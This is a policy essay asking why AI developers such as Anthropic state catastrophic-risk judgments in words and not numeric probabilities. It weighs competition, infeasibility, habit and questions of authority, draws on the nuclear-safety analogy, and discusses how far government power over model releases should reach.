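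According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky defends flexibility on the grounds that Anthropic's risk reports are more likely to be honest because they cannot block a release. This is a serious argument against a binding limit, because if an estimate of 1% stops a release, staff under pressure may find reasons to arrive at 0.9%. But it is also an argument for publishing estimates. If no figure in a risk report can stop a release, Anthropic gives up little discretion by including one, yet it still gives its conclusions in words.

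Competition could discourage companies from giving numbers in two ways. A company that publishes a 1% risk may look more dangerous than a competitor whose risk is 3% but who publishes nothing, and a company that obeys a limit may fall behind if its competitors don't. Anthropic told investors that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times.

If competition were the main reason for avoiding numbers, Anthropic would probably propose them for rules that bind everyone, since these would not put it at a disadvantage. Its recommendations for the whole industry instead use terms such as "significantly more likely", and its draft bill used "foreseeable and imminent". Either Anthropic has other motives, such as keeping its discretion under a future law, or it doubts that anyone could apply the numbers.

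### What does a forecast of 10% to 25% mean?

In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation between 10% and 25%. He included misuse and conflict as well as failures of the AI itself. Nolan describes the estimate more narrowly, as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

Amodei's forecast covers every developer's systems, including those not yet built, and has no stated end date, so it is not an estimate for any one model. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, the yearly chance would be about 1% to 2.8%. If five developers also contributed equally, each would add about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year. But if nearly all the risk comes from future models, today's models add almost nothing. The forecast is therefore compatible with Anthropic's rating of "low" for its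 current risks.

Amodei's 25% forecast also isn't a limit, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to stop if he raises it to 30%. He could even consider a 10% risk far too high and still forecast it, because other companies and governments influence the outcome.

Still, Amodei has put a range on the whole future of AI, so he can hardly object in principle to putting one on a model that the company has tested for months. He could reply that people would rely on an official estimate, so it needs a method that a personal forecast doesn't. Anthropic could address that by publishing the range of its staff's opinions, labelled as such.

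The forecast also makes it unclear what Anthropic means by "low". If the total risk is 10% or more, Anthropic may expect most of it to come from competitors or later models, or its "low" may include probabilities that most people would call high. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a civilisation-scale disaster is 50 times the limit that Britain's workplace safety regulator proposed for an accident that kills 50 people. Even a rough figure for each model would show which interpretation is right.

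### Testing the two explanations

Infeasibility and avoidance often predict the same thing, which is that developers will use words. The table lists cases in which the predictions differ.

| Question | If numbers are infeasible | If developers avoid them | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do organisations that sell no models give numbers? | No | Yes | Evaluators and governments mostly don't; some researchers do |
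| Do developers give wide ranges? | Yes, where there is some evidence | No | No |
| Do developers treat cybercrime differently from loss of control? | Yes, because cybercrime has better data | No | They use words for both |
| Do developers make private estimates? | Rarely | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic report making some |

The first row is the best evidence that avoidance is not the full explanation. METR earns nothing from selling Claude, and it too gave its verdicts in words. American, British and EU officials have not set a maximum probability of catastrophe either. But these organisations have motives of their own. METR depends on developers for access to unpublished material. A government that announced an acceptable number of deaths would have to defend it to voters, and Viscusi notes that safety agencies prefer to promise that cars and food will be "safe". Researchers at SaferAI and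 the Forecasting Research Institute, who have the least to lose, do publish figures.

Infeasibility explains the next two rows less well. Uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range. For example, a developer could put the yearly chance of a large biological attack with its model's help between 0.001% and 0.5%. It could also adopt a lenient provisional limit, say 5%, and tighten it as the estimates improved. This would do little harm to a developer that lacked only good data. Yet developers give no more numbers for cybercrime than for loss of control.

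Someone who thinks numeric limits are infeasible can answer that a bad number is worse than none, because readers forget the caveats. Critics reply that nuclear engineers faced the same problem. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early critique of Anthropic's approach, points out that reactor accidents were also poorly understood in the 1970s and argues that estimating their risk made the industry more cautious. The nuclear example supports publishing estimates more than setting a binding limit, since American regulators thought the estimates too uncertain to base licensing decisions on.

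Habit, rather than deliberate avoidance, may explain part of the pattern. Companies copied the structure of the first frameworks, which relied on capability thresholds, and Collman and colleagues note that few people in the young industry have experience of formal risk management. But habit is a weaker excuse in 2026 than in 2023, because critics have been asking for numbers since then.

### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable?

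A third explanation is that a private company has no authority to decide what risk the public should bear. Amodei has said he is deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. In other industries, public bodies chose the figures. Commissioners appointed by the president set the American goals for nuclear safety, and Dutch law sets the maximum risk near hazardous plants.

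A company also has the wrong incentives for setting the limit. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and removes the risk would leave society $8 billion a year better off in expectation, but shareholders at least $1 billion a year worse off. Left to itself, the company would probably choose a limit that is too lax.

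The usual reply is that a company decides to impose a model's risk when it releases the model, even if it names no figure. Collman and colleagues ask how much remaining risk OpenAI is willing to accept "on humanity's behalf". A developer that felt it lacked the authority to set a limit could publish a provisional one and invite a legislature to replace it. It could also publish only its estimates and let others judge them, since the objection is about who should set the limit and isn't a reason to leave out estimates.

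Such a developer would presumably also want some public authority to be able to set a limit. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but its leaked draft bill would have barred the Commerce Department from setting standards for what counts as a safe model.

There are reasons to be wary of giving officials that power. Mowshowitz says it is fair to ask whether anyone wants a government that can arbitrarily veto new models and use the veto as leverage. A dispute reported by Nolan supports this concern. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a disagreement over military uses. A district court found the government's actions retaliatory in August, but an appeals panel later upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

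A numeric limit in law would restrain officials as well as companies. An official who wants to punish a company can call almost any model a "significant risk", but would find it harder if the law required an independent panel's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe to be above 0.1% a year. This assumes the government could not choose the panel's members to get the estimate it wanted.
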